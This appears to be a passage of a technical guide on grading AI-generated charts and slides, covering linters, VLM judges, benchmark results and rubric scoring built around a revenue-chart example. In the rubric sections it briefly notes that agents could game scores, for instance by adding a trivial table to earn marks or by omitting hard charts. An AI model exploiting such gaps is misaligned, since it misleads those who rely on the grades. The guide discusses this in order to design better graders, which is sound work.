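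The models did worst on charts with scales that run in an unusual direction. They gave the answer the misleading scale suggests 66.9% of the time and the right answer only 24.5% of the time. In a native chart, this fault is one of the easiest for a program to detect, because a linter can find an inverted value axis by reading one attribute.

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, the 2025 study that tried replacing charts with extracted tables, also measures whether models answer questions about charts correctly, not whether they flag misleading ones, so neither study can provide a false-alarm rate. Both still matter to a grader because a VLM judge may have to read a trend from the chart to compare it with the slide's title. If the judge misreads an inverted axis, it could pass a title that says the opposite of what the data show.

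Newer models are harder to fool. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 70.5% of the 305 questions in Misleading ChartQA's test set. The paper then adds a framework called ChartCynics, which examines each chart in two ways. In one, a model inspects enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes without seeing the question, so the question can't influence what it finds. In the other, a program transcribes the chart's text and numbers. A final step compares the two results and chooses an answer.

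With the framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.3% of questions correctly and fell into the trap on 9.5%, down from 19.3% without it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 60.7% with the framework and 74.4% after extra training on the benchmark's training questions. The small model's gain from the framework alone is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report two baselines for the model, 45.6% and 52.1%.

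The tests of the separate parts are useful for designing a grader. Enlarged crops helped the small model read the charts, raising its accuracy from 52.1% to 57.4%, but it was misled just as often as before. Using only the transcribed text lowered accuracy to 46.9%, probably because axis ticks and data labels can't be distinguished without their positions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether checking for misleading features harmed performance on sound charts. ChartCynics answered 94.3% of 122 questions about sound charts correctly, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a specialized chart model. This is reassuring, but the comparison isn't with the same model without the framework, so it doesn't show whether the framework reduces accuracy. It also doesn't show how many sound charts the framework would wrongly flag.

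Mahbub and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. One model call extracts the chart's structure, including its data, axis limits and direction, and a second call answers the question using both the image and that description. The benchmark has 800 pairs of charts, and each pair shows the same data in a sound version and a misleading one. Models answer on a seven-point scale, and the *Deception Score* is the average increase in their error when they see the misleading version.

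| Model | Image only | Structure extracted first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |

The extra step helped eight of the ten models and made the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 2B, slightly worse. A model can also improve overall but make new errors on some charts. Qwen3-VL 32B's overall score improved from 0.621 to 0.365 (lower is better), but its score on truncated axes worsened from 0.15 to 0.30.

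Mahbub and colleagues examined 50 misleading charts and found two main reasons for failure. Sometimes the extraction step produced the wrong values, which every later step relied on. In other cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported an inverted axis in the first step but then answered as if the axis were normal. A VLM judge that has already flagged a fault may therefore still misread the chart in a later check.

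### Choose the method by the kind of file

For native charts, the linter should come first, because it reads the true settings and its false-alarm rate can be very low. It can also cover more than it did on Misviz, since a native file shows whether a chart is 3D and usually whether its percentages add up. Sizes that don't match their printed values, the most common fault in Misviz, are less of a problem here because Office calculates the height of each bar from the stored data. A typed label or a stale cache can still cause a mismatch, but comparing the chart with the source cells catches those.

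A VLM has fewer uses on native charts, but it can still look for overlapping bars in the rendered slide, check automatic axes, and judge whether a line chart's range is reasonable. Its reading of an axis minimum should never override a value set explicitly in the file.

A linter can also check some picture charts. If the agent supplied its plotting code, the grader can rerun it and read the axis settings from the figure object. In Matplotlib, `ax.get_ylim()` returns the limits, `ax.get_yscale()` shows whether the scale is logarithmic, and `ax.yaxis_inverted()` shows whether the axis runs backwards. These settings are as exact as those in a native chart if the new image matches the one in the deck. The grader can also read exact tick positions from some vector images.

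If only a raster image is available, a VLM is the better choice, but it shouldn't do the whole job in one step. The grader can give it an enlarged crop of each axis and ask for the tick labels from bottom to top or left to right. A program then applies the rules to the list. From the revenue chart's labels, "100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110", the program can report that the columns don't start at zero. A person can also check the saved list against the image in a few seconds.

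Asking the model a separate, open question, such as "Does anything in this chart misrepresent the data?", can catch faults that no rule covers. Given the false-alarm rates so far, the grader should look at the chart when the model flags a fault, rather than deduct marks for the flag alone. The model should have to name the fault and quote the evidence, as in "The bar labelled 107 is taller than the bar labelled 110", so that the grader can check the claim by measuring the bars. The grader can do little with a vague claim such as "The chart may exaggerate growth."

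## Check labels and text against the chart

Even when a chart's bars and axis are correct, readers can't interpret it without knowing whether it shows dollars or euros, and a wrong title can mislead them about the data. The grader therefore checks that the labels identify what the chart plots, then checks every statement about the chart against the data.

### Check that the labels are complete

A reader has to be able to find out what the chart measures, in which unit and for which period, what each colour means, and where the figures came from. For a native chart, a program can look for most of this in the file:

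| Item | Where to look in the file | Harmless to leave out if |
|---|---|---|
| Chart title | `c:title` in the chart | The slide title names the measure |
| Axis titles | `c:title` in each axis | The labels explain themselves, as "Q1" to "Q4" do |
| Unit | Titles, `c:numFmt`, `c:dispUnits` | The data labels include it |
| Legend | `c:legend` | There is one series, or each line has its name beside it |
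| Value axis | `c:delete` in the axis | Every bar has a data label |
| Period | Titles and category labels | The document covers a single stated period |
| Source note | Text boxes on the page | The document names one source for all its charts |

An element in the file doesn't guarantee useful text on the page. If a chart has several series and an empty title element, Office displays the words "Chart Title". If the series have no names, the legend lists "Series1" and "Series2". In a chart with one series, though, Office may display the series name as a title even if the file has no title element. `c:dispUnits` can make an axis show 110 for a stored value of 110,000,000, but the word "Millions" appears only if the file also has a `c:dispUnitsLbl` element.

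Only the rendered chart shows whether labels overlap, run off the edge or are too small to read. Office drops some category labels when they don't fit, so a chart of twelve months may show only six labels. That's harmless for months, because readers can fill in the missing ones from their order, but a chart of twelve products needs every label.

A VLM can look for these faults, but it may also report labelling problems that don't exist. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) tested three models on charts with known faults and on 285 corrected charts. On the corrected charts, Claude-4.5 reported 250 nonexistent faults, GPT-5.2 418 and Gemini-3 625, or 0.9 to 2.2 per chart. "Deceptive labeling" was GPT-5.2's second most common false report. It's safer to ask the model a narrow question, such as "Which labels are cut off or overlap?"

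A rubric that demands every item on every chart would also fail many ordinary charts. *ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 100 charts from Wikimedia Commons and found that only about 48% labelled their data points and 38% had a legend. Those charts aren't necessarily good, but they show that neither item is standard. A better criterion describes what the reader should be able to learn, for example, "The slide makes clear that the columns show revenue in $ million for 2025." If the client is likely to copy the chart into other documents, the unit and period should be inside the chart, because the slide title won't go with it.

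### List every claim about the chart

Statements about a chart can be a long way from it. The revenue figures may appear in the slide title, in a callout above the bars, in the speaker notes and again in the summary at the front of the deck. The check has six steps:

1. Collect the text from slide titles, chart titles, callouts, captions, body text, speaker notes, alt text and summaries, along with any message the agent sent with the file.
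2. Split it into single claims. "Revenue rose 16% to a record $118 million" contains three: a change, a ranking and a value.
3. Record each claim's exact words and location, then its measure, unit and periods.
4. Classify it as a value, a change, a ranking, a trend or a cause.
5. Calculate the correct answer from the reference values, and compare it with the claim.
6. If the claim is wrong, search the rest of the deliverable for the same error.

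In step 5, the grader should also compare the claim with the plotted values. If the title agrees with the bars but not with the accounts, correcting the title alone would leave the bars wrong.

Here is one claim of each type about the revenue chart:

| Type | Claim | What the data give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Q4 revenue was $110 million" | 110 | Correct |
| Change | "Revenue up 16% since Q1" | 7.8% | Wrong |
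| Ranking | "Q4 was the best quarter of the year" | 110 is the highest of the four | Correct |
| Trend | "Growth is accelerating" | Quarterly growth of 2.0%, 2.9% and 2.8% | Not supported |
| Cause | "New pricing lifted revenue" | Nothing about pricing | Needs other evidence |

"A record $118 million" would need more than this chart even if the number were right, because a record depends on earlier years.

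Splitting text into claims can lose important words. In an example from *ChartFI* (2026), which tests models' descriptions of charts, an extraction step turns "significantly increase" into "increases", so the checker passes a weaker claim than the one the reader sees. *ChartFI* compared four checking methods on 938 points. The most accurate was to show a model the chart and the whole description, without extracting claims first. Having a model write code to check the claims did worse than asking a model directly, because the code often contained logical errors.

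That is a good reason not to let a model improvise the code, but a weaker reason to avoid calculation. A grader with a native chart has the exact values, and a few tested formulas cover most differences, percentage changes and rankings. The list of claims also shows which statements nobody has checked. To catch lost words, the grader can give a model the full text and the list and ask what is missing from the list.

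### Recalculate changes and check their base

The title's 16% is far above the correct 7.8%. The tolerance rule for native charts allows a rate given as a whole percentage to be off by half a percentage point, so "up 8%" would pass.

The grader can also work backwards to find the cause of the error. The 16% in the title could be rounded from any rate between 15.5% and 16.5%, so fourth-quarter revenue would be between 117.8 and 118.8. The only whole number in that range is 118, the figure in the draft. "The title still uses the draft's 118" is more useful to the agent than "the title is wrong", and the grader now knows to search the deck for "118" and for a rise of "$16 million".

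Rounded inputs call for a wider allowance. If the grader has only the printed labels, 102 could stand for anything from 101.5 to 102.5, and 110 for anything from 109.5 to 110.5. The growth rate then lies between

109.5 / 102.5 − 1 = 6.8% and 110.5 / 101.5 − 1 = 8.9%

A title of "up 9%" could therefore be right, and the grader would need the unrounded figures to reject it, but no rounding can produce 16%.

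**Percentages and percentage points** are easy to confuse when the measure is itself a percentage. A profit margin that falls from 31% to 29% is down 2 percentage points, or 6.5%. "Margin down 2%" would mean a fall to 30.4%. Most readers will guess the meaning if the chart is next to the title, but someone who reads only the summary may not. The mistake matters more when the starting value is small. A market share that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and "up 2%" hides that. A program can flag a claim for review when the series holds percentages and the claimed percent change equals the difference between two of them.

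**A wrong base period** attaches a correct number to the wrong comparison. Fourth-quarter revenue is 7.8% higher than in the first quarter, 5.8% higher than in the second and 2.8% higher than in the third. "Up 8% on the previous quarter" is therefore wrong, because 8% is the rise since the first quarter. "Up 8% on last year" can't be checked against the four bars, because none of them shows last year. To diagnose such errors, a program can calculate the change between every pair of periods and report any that match the claim. Four quarters have only 6 pairs, but twelve months have 66, so a match among monthly figures could easily be a coincidence.

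In Excel, a chart title can take its text from a cell, and a formula in that cell can calculate the growth rate. The title then changes when somebody corrects the data. This link appears in the file as a `c:strRef` element inside the title. A PowerPoint slide title has no such link to the chart below it, so the grader should recheck the title after every correction.

### The mistakes models make in chart text

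In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had six AI systems write captions for charts and asked trained annotators to mark the errors in each sentence. Of the 1,187 captions, 82% contained at least one factual error.

The study sorts errors into seven types. Two, broken sentences and bad grammar, are easy to see. An *out-of-context* error introduces something that isn't in the chart, such as another product. The other four appear below, with examples for the revenue chart and error rates for GPT-4V, the most accurate per sentence of the six systems. Each rate is the share of sentences with that kind of statement in which the statement was wrong.

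| Error | Example | VisText charts | Pew charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Q3 revenue was $104 million" | 40% | 8% |
| Label | "Revenue was highest in Q3" | 33% | 9% |
| Trend | "Revenue fell during the year" | 21% | 17% |
| Magnitude | "Revenue rose steeply" | 24% | 33% |

GPT-4V made many more value errors on charts from the VisText dataset than on those from the Pew Research Center, possibly because Pew charts usually have printed values and VisText charts usually don't. The last two rates for Pew come from only 12 and 6 sentences, so they mean little. The rates are also a poor forecast for a current agent, because GPT-4V is a 2023 model and the systems wrote from images, whereas an agent that builds a deck can read the data in the cells. The error types are still a useful checklist.

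Grading each caption as a whole can also give a false ranking. On VisText charts, 52% of the captions from UniChart, a small specialist model, had no errors, compared with 17% of GPT-4V's. But UniChart wrote fewer than two sentences per caption, while GPT-4V wrote nearly six and got a larger share of them right. A grader who fails a text for a single error will favour agents that write less, so it's fairer to record the result for each claim.

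Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of correcting the captions. In one, GPT-4V read the chart and rewrote the caption. In the other, a specialist model converted the chart to a table, and GPT-4 then used the table to correct the caption. On captions by GPT-4V and another general-purpose model, GPT-4V approved 61% of its own corrections but only 36% of those made from the table. Human annotators, however, found about half as many errors overall with the table method. In one case, GPT-4V kept every wrong percentage and only reordered the items. So the model that wrote a slide's text should not be the only one to check it.

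### How well models check claims

*ChartCheck* directly tests how well people and automated methods check claims against charts. Akhtar and colleagues collected 1,683 charts and had people write 10,480 claims about them. Roughly half the claims were true, so guessing would score about 50%. People judged 95.7% of claims correctly. The best automated method, which converted each chart to a table with DePlot and passed it to a trained classifier, scored 73.8%, and GPT-4V scored 72.9%.

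The trained classifier was right on 82% of claims about bar charts but only 62% of those about line charts. It also did worse on charts with a legend (65%) than on those without one (75%), though charts with legends tend to be more complicated in other ways. On images with several charts, it scored 50%, no better than guessing, which is a good reason to give a checker one chart at a time.

A checker's explanation can sound convincing even when it's wrong. Annotators rated 100 of GPT-4V's explanations and found over 90% very readable and coherent, but about half were completely wrong or had major errors. One described 45% as "more than half". If a grader uses a model's explanation as evidence, it should require the two values being compared and the calculation, so that a program can repeat it.

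Newer models read charts better. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) tested newer models on 107 questions that GPT-4V had got wrong, and credits the improvement to GPT-5 rather than to the wording of the prompts. Using only questions that GPT-4V had failed exaggerates the difference between the two models.

AI models are still weak at checking claims that the chart can't settle, such as "Up 8% on last year" when the chart shows only this year. *ChartHal* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 models often invented an answer when a question contradicted the chart or asked about something it didn't contain, and that more reasoning effort helped little in the cases examined. If a checker has to label such a claim "true" or "false", it will be wrong either way, so the options should include "the chart doesn't show this". The question also shouldn't assume that the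 claim is true. "What was the growth from Q1 to Q4?" is safer than "Why did revenue rise by 16%?"

The text may influence the checker. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees a scientific figure with a caption that is about 70% correct but has two or three subtle false claims. A judge then decides whether the model's description of the figure follows the caption or the image. The same risk arises when a grader shows a VLM the whole revenue slide, with "up 16%" in large type above the bars. To reduce this risk, the grader can crop out the title, have the model read the chart, and only then compare the result with the title.

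Another approach is to pair each claim with both the original evidence and a slightly altered copy, as *SciTrue* (2026) does to compare eleven models. If a checker accepts "up 8% since Q1" for both the correct chart and a copy with the last bar changed to 118, it hasn't used the bars to reach its verdict.

### Correct numbers with a misleading message

A title can mislead even when its number and the chart are both right. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) studied how often this happens on social media. They collected 9,958 Twitter posts from May 2020 to September 2021 that contained COVID-19 charts, and recorded design faults in the charts and reasoning errors in the posts.

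Of the 1,539 posts that used a chart to argue for or against a response to the pandemic, 1,291 (84%) contained a reasoning error. The most common error, found in 691 posts, was inferring a cause from the chart. Posts also picked out data or dates that suited the argument (575) and judged the numbers against an arbitrary threshold (453). Design faults such as truncated or double axes were no more common in posts with reasoning errors (11%) than in those without (13%). According to a University of Utah summary (2023), visual tricks caused the post's author to misread the chart in under 1% of cases.

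The 84% is weak evidence about business decks, because the posts came from people arguing about a pandemic rather than agents writing for a finance team, and one researcher coded the full set. The comparison of design faults is more useful. If misleading arguments are as common on well-drawn charts as on badly drawn ones, a chart linter will miss most of those arguments.

**A chosen time window** can reverse the message of correct figures. Lisnic and colleagues reproduce a post whose author compared US COVID cases in the summers of 2020 and 2021 to argue that vaccination had failed. The comparison left out the sharp fall in early 2021. The revenue chart could have the same fault. Suppose the previous year's quarters were 108, 109, 111 and 115. "Revenue up 8% since Q1" would still be correct, but fourth-quarter revenue would be down 4.3% on the year before, and annual revenue would be down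 4.5%, from 443 to 423. If the company's revenue always drops in the first quarter, the rise in the title may just be seasonal.

A program can detect that risk by repeating the title's calculation from other reasonable starting points, such as the same quarter a year earlier, and flagging the title if a rise becomes a fall. This works only if the grader has data from outside the chart. Whether the agent should have mentioned the fall depends on the client's question. A board reviewing the year needs to know about it, while a team tracking recovery since a first-quarter outage may reasonably start from that quarter.

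**A causal title** adds a claim that the chart usually can't support. "New pricing lifts revenue 8%" gives the right growth rate, but four bars can't show what revenue would have been at the old prices. A program can check the timing. If the new prices began in the third quarter, they can't have caused the rise in the second. Even if the timing fits, the grader should look for other evidence of a cause, such as a comparison with customers who kept the old prices. Without it, the title should give only the growth rate, and the text can offer pricing as a possible explanation.

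### How much a slanted title matters

Two experiments show that readers often take a chart's message from its title. For *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (2018), Kong, Liu and Karahalios showed 104 people two charts that each supported two opposite stories. One plotted US military spending, which had risen in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. Some people saw a true title about the rise, and others saw a true title about the fall.

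When the researchers later asked for each chart's main message, 101 answers favored one side, and 77 of those favored the same side as the title. Yet at least 80% of people in every group described the information as neutral, often because it consisted of statistics. In this experiment, the titles influenced what readers remembered but had no significant effect on their opinions about the policies.

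Writers don't always notice their own slant. In a separate part of the study, when people were asked to write neutral titles for the same charts, about 30% of their titles favoured a side. Telling an agent to "use neutral titles" may therefore not be enough, though the study tested only people.

*Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019) tested more obvious mismatches. Half of the 200 participants saw charts that visually emphasized the story opposite to the title, and the other half saw charts that left out the data behind the title. Across both groups, about a third of the 398 recalled messages matched the title, 17% matched the chart, and the rest named only the general topic. Even when the chart contained no data to support the title, 60% of answers called the title appropriate.

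The participants were members of the public, the topics were political, and many people remembered neither message. But a reviewer who glances at a slide and sees nothing wrong with its title may be making the same mistake they did. The grader should at least confirm that each chart plots the measure its title mentions. A program can often do this by comparing the title's words with the series names and units.

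Judging the slant is harder. "Revenue up 8% since Q1" and "Quarterly growth stalls below 3%" both fit the revenue chart, so you can't choose between them by calculation. People also disagree about such cases. When four annotators rated how deceptive 400 of the COVID-19 posts were, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Lisnic and colleagues dropped the general question of deceptiveness and looked for specific reasoning errors instead.

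A rubric can do the same. Graders may disagree about whether a slide meets "The title is not misleading", but they can check the deck for "The title does not credit new pricing with the rise unless the deck gives evidence for it." For the time window, the criterion could be "If the title reports growth since Q1, the slide also states that Q4 revenue is lower than a year earlier."

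## Combine the checks into a grade

The grader has a list of findings about the revenue slide, for example that the bars match the accounts, the columns start at zero, and the title gives the wrong growth rate. Turning the list into a grade requires written criteria, a rule for how much each failure lowers the grade, and a program, model or person to apply each criterion. Poor choices here can give a chart with wrong numbers a high grade, even if every check worked.

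### Write criteria that two graders would mark alike

Two graders often disagree about a chart because the criterion leaves something for them to decide. "The chart is accurate" doesn't specify which numbers to check, what to compare them with or how large a difference matters. A better criterion names the chart, the part to look at and the expected answer:

| Vague | Precise |
|---|---|
| The chart is accurate | The columns for Q1 to Q4 plot 102, 104, 107 and 110 |
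| The axis is appropriate | The value axis of the revenue chart starts at zero |
| The title is correct | Any growth rate in the title is 7.8%, or 8% if rounded |
| The chart is clearly labelled | The slide makes clear that the columns show revenue in $ million for 2025 |
| The chart is easy to read | No label in the revenue chart is cut off or covered |

The word "any" in the third row settles a case that graders would otherwise argue about. A title with no growth rate passes.

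Each criterion should test one thing. *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 238 slide-making tasks, uses a single question to cover the axis labels, units, legends and data explanations of every chart in a deck. If one chart out of eight lacks a unit, the deck fails the question, just as it would if no chart had any labels. The question requires legends only "where needed", so graders can also disagree about which charts need one.

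A small error in a question's wording can lead a grader to fail a sound chart. Another *PresentBench* question requires heights in bar charts and line charts to be proportional to their values. That is right for bars, but a grader who applies it literally will fail any line chart whose axis starts above zero. For three of the questions about charts, the judge must answer "no" if the deck has no charts, diagrams or tables, so an agent could gain three marks by adding a trivial table to a deck that didn't need one.

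The simplest way to test a draft criterion is to have two people apply it separately to a few charts, then rewrite it if they disagree. Experts' drafts need review too. For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two finance professionals tried to solve each task, which someone else had written, from the instructions alone. Only 70% of the released tasks passed this review in the first round, and the team dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidates. Those figures cover whole tasks in every category, not just chart criteria. The experts spent about 380 hours on the visualization tasks, or nearly 16 hours for each of the 24 in the benchmark.

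### A rubric for a valuation chart

One of those 24 tasks asks for a "football field" chart, which bankers use to compare estimates of what a share is worth. Each horizontal bar runs from the lowest to the highest price that one valuation method gives. The rubric has 24 criteria:

| What the criteria cover | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chart type, title and order of the bars | 3 | The chart is a horizontal bar chart |
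| Axis | 3 | The axis starts at $15.00 |
| Colours | 6 | The bar for precedent transactions is dark blue |
| Bar ends | 6 | The discounted cash flow bar runs from 41.89 to 51.56 |
| Data labels | 6 | The labels on that bar read "41.89" and "51.56" |

Most of these are good criteria because each names one element and one expected answer. The $15 start is also fair, because the task's instructions specify it and these are range bars.

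*SpreadsheetBench 2* treats rule-based checking as impractical for charts and gives every criterion to a VLM judge. But a judge that sees only an image can't confirm the end of a bar to the cent. The axis covers $50, so on a plot 1,000 pixels wide each pixel represents 5 cents. If the grader can place ticks and bar ends to within one pixel, measurement is only certain to catch errors of more than 20 cents. A judge that passes "starts at 41.89" has probably read the label next to the bar, which the next criterion already tests, so both criteria could pass even if the bar and its label disagree.

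A native chart's file contains the exact numbers. An agent would typically build this chart from stacked bars, with an invisible part 41.89 long followed by a visible part 9.67 long. A program can read both values and add them to get 51.56. It can also check where the labels come from. The ordinary data label on the visible part would print 9.67, so to show "51.56", an agent has to type it in or take it from a cell.

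### Give each criterion to a program, a model or a person

Rule-based checking is more practical than *SpreadsheetBench 2* suggests. The experts already wrote a separate rubric for every task, and "the axis starts at $15.00" takes only a few lines of code to check. Checking is difficult mainly because agents can build the same chart in different ways, such as with stacked bars, thick lines between high and low points, or a pasted picture. A program written for stacked bars should report that it couldn't read the other two, so the grader can use another method.

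This is a reasonable division of work:

| Type of criterion | Checker |
|---|---|
| Plotted values, axis limits, growth rates, native or picture | Program |
| Overlapping or cut-off labels, hidden bars, colours that look alike | VLM judge |
| Whether a line chart's range is fair, whether a substitute chart is acceptable, whether the title leaves out something the board needs | Person |
| Any criterion on which the program and the judge disagree | Person |

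Almost all 24 criteria for the valuation chart belong in the first row. Even the colour criteria can go there if the rubric defines "light blue" as a range of colour values.

A judge can also be given both kinds of evidence. PPTArena, a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, gives its judges a list of structural differences between files as well as images of the slides. From the list, a judge can see that an axis minimum changed from 0 to 100 even if it misses the change in the image. This helps when an edit could have many side effects. For a single known value, comparing the numbers in code is safer than asking a model to interpret the list. Chen and colleagues classify PPTArena's criteria as specific to each task but not fine-grained, so a low score may not show what went wrong.

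It makes sense to run build and scripted checks before asking a model to inspect the rendered charts. *SeaSlides* (Fang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a slide-making system that works in this order, moving to visual inspection only after the earlier checks pass. The paper reports tests of two versions of the system on 40 tasks, with one stage removed at a time. Without the build-error stage, the average quality score fell from 4.06 to 2.54 out of 5 in one version and from 4.05 to 3.68 in the other. Without the visual inspection, the averages fell much less, to 3.95 and 3.90. The experiment concerns repairing slides, not grading them, but the same order makes sense for grading because a judge can't assess the labels of a chart that won't open.

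For the criteria that go to a judge, Chen and colleagues ask each question in a separate call to make the judging easier. With an average of 54 questions per task, that takes about 13,000 calls to grade one system, plus one more for every slide. They didn't test how much the separate calls improve the grades. Giving the numerical criteria to a program lowers the cost either way.

### How well VLM judges agree with people

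*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes a useful check on its own judge, GLM-4.6V. Two more models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-plus, graded the same charts with the same rubrics, and a majority vote of the three settled each criterion. People with at least two years' experience in finance then marked all 806 criteria for the charts made by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them:

| Type of criterion | Majority vote | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.7-plus | GLM-4.6V |
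|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 95.1% | 93.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Format | 93.5% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| All | 94.5% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The majority vote differed from the human marks on about 44 of the 806 criteria. Voting scored only 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone, so a grader with a limited budget might use one strong judge and spend the savings on human review of doubtful cases.

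The 95.1% on data criteria measures agreement with people, and it is unclear from the paper whether those people opened the workbooks or looked only at the rendered charts. If they saw only the charts, they could have accepted a correct label on a wrong bar, as the judges could. The audit also covers only the best of the eight models, and weaker models may make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

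The three judges ranked the eight models in similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between pairs of judges, where 1 means identical rankings. Their scores were less consistent, and GPT-5.5 scored seven of the eight models higher than Qwen3.7-plus did, by up to 8.7 points. A grader can therefore use any of these judges to compare two agents, as long as the same judge scores both, but shouldn't apply a pass mark set for one judge to another judge's scores.

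### Decide what each failure costs

If the 24 criteria of the valuation rubric count equally, each is worth about 4 points out of 100. An agent that plots the wrong range for one valuation method, and labels the bar with that same range, fails two criteria and still scores 92. An agent that gets every number wrong and all the formatting right scores 50. Using the wrong colour for all six bars loses three times as many points as getting one valuation wrong.

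Some failures should *void* the chart, giving it a score of zero whatever else is right. These include wrong values, correct values plotted against the wrong quarters, and an axis that makes a rise look like a fall. Other failures leave the chart usable, so they should only lower its score.

Here is a rubric for the revenue slide. It assumes that the client would like an editable chart but doesn't need one.

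| | Criterion | Checker | If not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slide has a chart of the company's revenue for Q1 to Q4 of 2025 | VLM judge | Void |
| 2 | The columns for Q1 to Q4 plot 102, 104, 107 and 110, with larger values higher up | Program | Void |
| 3 | Every value printed on the chart matches the accounts, allowing for rounding | Program | Void |
| 4 | Any growth rate in the title is 7.8%, or 8% if rounded | Program | −40 |
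| 5 | The value axis starts at zero | Program | −25 |
| 6 | The slide makes clear that the columns show revenue in $ million for 2025 | VLM judge | −15 |
| 7 | No label in the chart is cut off or covered | VLM judge | −10 |
| 8 | The chart is native and its data can be edited | Program | −10 |

The score is

score = V × (100 − total deductions)

where V is 1 if the chart meets criteria 1 to 3 and 0 if it fails any of them. The next table compares this score with a simple pass rate, in which all eight criteria count equally:

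| Version of the slide | Criteria failed | Score | Simple pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title still says 16% | 4 | 60 | 88% |
| Columns start at 100 | 5 | 75 | 88% |
| Chart is a picture | 8 | 90 | 88% |
| Q4 column drawn at 118 but labelled "110", title corrected | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Draft figure of 118 used throughout | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 63% |

A slide with a chart that can't be edited and a slide with a column of the wrong height both have a simple pass rate of 88%.

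The stale title doesn't void the chart, because the columns are right and the title can be fixed in a few seconds. But the slide still shouldn't go to the board, so accepting it needs a separate rule, which could be that this slide must meet criteria 1 to 4 whatever its score. The weights are a matter of judgement. If the client plans to paste the slide titles into a summary without the charts, failing criterion 4 should void the slide too.

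The grader should report the number of void charts in a deck next to the average score. Nine perfect charts and one void chart average 90, so a deck can score well even when readers can't rely on one of its charts.

If all the agent's attempts at a chart are void, they all score zero and training can't favour the better ones. One solution is to give a void chart up to 0.2, in proportion to the share of its values that are right, and to scale valid charts from 0.3 to 1. The slide that uses 118 throughout has three correct values out of four, so it would score 0.15. The slide with only the stale title would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. A chart with one wrong value out of fifty would score just under 0.2, still below any chart with no wrong values.

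### What the same faults cost in published benchmarks

*PresentBench* has a judge decide, for each slide, whether everything on it agrees with the source documents. In a line, scatter or radar chart, every data point must match the original exactly, and a matching trend isn't enough. A slide that only partly meets a criterion fails it.

But a failure lowers the final score only slightly. This check is one of five equally weighted parts that are averaged into the final score. In a deck of 20 slides, one wrong chart therefore loses a twentieth of a fifth, or 1 point out of 100. A spelling mistake anywhere in the deck loses about 1.5 points, because spelling is one of 13 questions in its part. The wrong chart can lose about 1.7 more points if the task's separate list of required facts includes the figure that the chart gets wrong. The judge also works from a PDF, so it can't check whether the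 points on an unlabelled line match the data exactly.

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *AIDABENCH*, a benchmark of 603 data-analysis tasks, put much more weight on correct data. One prompt checks the chart against a list of facts written for the task, and another covers eight fixed points about readability. If C and R are the shares of points met on each list, the score is

0.7 × C + 0.3 × R

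If the list of facts for the revenue chart has one item per quarter, a chart with a wrong fourth column of 118 loses 17.5 of the 70 points for facts. A chart whose columns start at 100 fails only the readability check on axis scaling, which is worth an eighth of the 30 readability points, or 3.75. It would score about 96, even though it makes a 7.8% rise look fivefold. A perfectly readable chart with every number wrong would still get 30.

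| Scoring method | One wrong column | Columns starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric for the revenue slide | 100 | 25 |
| Yang and colleagues, with four facts to check | 17.5 | 3.75 |
| Chen and colleagues, in a deck of 20 slides | 1 to 3 | About 1 |

The last row would be lower in any case because it covers a whole deck, where one slide can't count for much. It still shows why a deck's overall score is a poor way to find a bad chart.

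*SeaSlides* (Fang et al.) gives all the charts, tables and diagrams in a deck a single score from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5 sets the score by considering data, labels, structure and legibility together. No fault carries a fixed deduction, so a 4 could mean a crowded legend or a wrong number. The model must also list the problems it found, and that list is more useful than the score to anyone fixing the deck.

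*SeaSlides* handles missing charts well. It lowers the score when a required chart is missing, even if the rest of the deck has no faults. In the tests with stages removed, it also gave low scores to decks that failed to render instead of leaving them out of the average. Without rules like these, an agent could raise its average by leaving out the charts it finds difficult.

### Decide what happens when evidence is missing

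Yang and colleagues count anything the judge can't verify from the image as a failure. This rule stops the judge from guessing and gives agents a reason to label their charts. It makes sense for anything the reader needs to see, but it also fails a correct native chart without data labels, even though a program could read the values from the file.

The rule can also count one fault many times. Yang and colleagues found that garbled non-English text accounted for 83.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on the chart tasks. If a missing font makes every label unreadable, the chart could fail each criterion that depends on a label, even if all its numbers are right. The chart does need fixing, but the feedback to the agent should identify the missing font instead of listing a dozen wrong values.

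Sometimes a lost mark is the grader's fault. In the scoring code on the *PresentBench* website, Chen and colleagues award a mark only if the judge's reply contains a "yes" in the required format, so the agent loses the mark if the judge answers in the wrong format. A grader should repeat the question when that happens.

A third result, "unverified", is useful alongside "met" and "not met". A criterion is not met if the task told the agent to supply its data and the agent didn't. It is unverified if the agent did what the task asked but the grader's tools can't read the result. In that case, the grader should try another method or ask for the data.

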